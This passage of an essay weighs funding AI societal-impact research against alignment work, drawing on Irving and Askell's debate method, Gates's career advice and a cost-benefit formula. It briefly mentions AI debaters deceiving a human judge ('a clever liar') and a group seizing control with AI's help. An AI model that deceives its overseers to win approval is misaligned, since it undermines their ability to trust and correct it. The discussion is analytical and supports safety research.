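Funders could therefore pay people to collect evidence now and leave much of the analysis to later, cheaper AI. Surveying 2,000 people twice a year at $20 per interview would cost $80,000 a year, well below the cost of one fellowship place at Anthropic. With participants' permission, the researchers should keep the full answers as well as the totals, so that they can later be used to study questions nobody has thought of yet. AI can already help collect the evidence, as Anthropic's automated interviewer did.

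### Would the money do more against catastrophe?

A funder who thinks AI may kill everyone could accept all these replies and still prefer to fund alignment research, because even a good study of workplace chatbots would help nobody if that happened. Mowshowitz expects very fast development to go "quite poorly" and probably to be fatal.

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) proposes experiments on people that would help researchers align AI. Supporters of social science sometimes cite its title as a reason to fund research on societal impacts, which the paper does not propose. Its main example is a method called debate, in which two AI systems argue over the answer to a question and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Developers would then train the systems to win. The hope is that telling the truth is the best way to win,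 because an honest debater can expose a liar's mistakes.

Whether debate works depends on the judge. A judge who is willing to correct a bias might reach answers they could never have found alone, but one who enjoys having a bias confirmed might reward a clever liar. Irving and Askell suspected that debate works only with judges above some level of ability. They proposed testing this immediately with people as the debaters, which requires someone who knows how to run experiments on human reasoning. They said OpenAI was hiring full-time researchers for the work. The work does not study AI's effects on jobs or friendships.

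The cognitive scientist Vael Gates later warned that readers had taken Irving and Askell's title too broadly. In *Social scientists interested in AI safety*, Gates estimated that the field had perhaps zero to two openings a year for the kind of job they described, and that these were for people with something close to a top quantitative PhD. One applicant for such a job at DeepMind said the early questions were about neural networks and programming, with none about research on people. The estimate is several years old, so there may be more openings now.

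Gates recommended that most social scientists who want to reduce the risks of AI do something else. Gates thought those with the skills should go straight into technical research, and others should consider governance, policy, operations, or building the AI safety community (Gates's favourite). Gates was also wary of sending many more people into surveys of AI researchers and similar work. Perhaps 5 to 20 people were already doing this work well, and good new questions were surprisingly hard to find.

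This is sensible advice for people who already want to make AI safety their career, but it applies less to everyone else. Funders can move money from societal impacts research to alignment much more easily than researchers can change fields. Gates found the prospect of imitating AI systems in experiments "not fun", because it had little to do with understanding people. A sociologist who feels the same way is unlikely to become an alignment researcher just because a foundation declines to fund a study of loneliness.

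To compare the uses of the money, a funder needs three numbers. Let *p* be the chance that AI goes well, *d* the amount by which a grant against catastrophe would raise that chance, and *e* the fraction by which the same grant, spent on impact research, would improve a world in which AI has gone well. If a catastrophe leaves nothing of value, impact research is the better buy when

*p × e > d*

Suppose $10 million spent on preventing catastrophe raises the chance of a good outcome by 1 in 100,000. A funder who puts the chance of a good outcome at 50% should choose impact research only if the same money would make the good world at least 0.002% better. An optimist at 90% would need about 0.0011%, and a pessimist at 10% would need 0.01%. The pessimist's threshold is nine times the optimist's, but nobody can estimate either how much the money would reduce the risk or how much it would improve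 the good world to within a factor of nine, so two funders who agree on the chance of catastrophe could still disagree about the grant.

The answer depends a lot on how far ahead the funder looks. Ten years of slightly greater loneliness are a tiny part of a future that lasts thousands of years, so a funder who counts that whole future will give most impact research a very small *e*. A funder who mainly cares about people alive today will give it a larger one.

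The number of people already working on a problem also matters. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that 1,000 people work on preventing catastrophe and 50 on a neglected question about AI's effects, and that doubling either group would do the same amount of good. Ten more researchers would then do about 18 times as much good in the smaller group, because they would enlarge it by 20% instead of 1%. If doubling the larger group would instead do 18 times as much good as doubling the smaller one, the ten researchers would do about the same amount of good in either. But a small field isn't always a neglected one. Gates's doubts about surveys concerned a very small field that may have had few good questions left.

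A funder can avoid part of this choice by paying for work that serves both aims. Research on concentrated power is the clearest case. CAIS included it among its fellowship's topics, along with public oversight of AI developers. A researcher might find out how many government offices depend on a single company's model, and who could order them to stop using it. The findings would help officials keep prices down and services running if AI goes well, and would show where a small group could most easily be stopped if it tried to seize control with AI's help. Unlike most of AI's social effects, a bad distribution of power could last for a very long time, which gives this work a larger *e*.

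Studies of human judgement can also serve both aims. If heavy use of AI makes people worse at spotting bad arguments, that would harm them as citizens and employees, and undermine alignment methods such as debate, which depend on human judges of a certain ability. Shen and Tamkin's experiment on programmers serves both aims in a similar way.

Researchers who want money from safety funders have a reason to claim that any project addresses a severe risk. They could say, for example, that a study of AI and handwriting protects humanity's independence. Funders can test such claims by asking applicants which severe risk the study concerns and what result would change somebody's mind about it. If applicants can't answer, funders should turn them down or judge their projects on social value alone.
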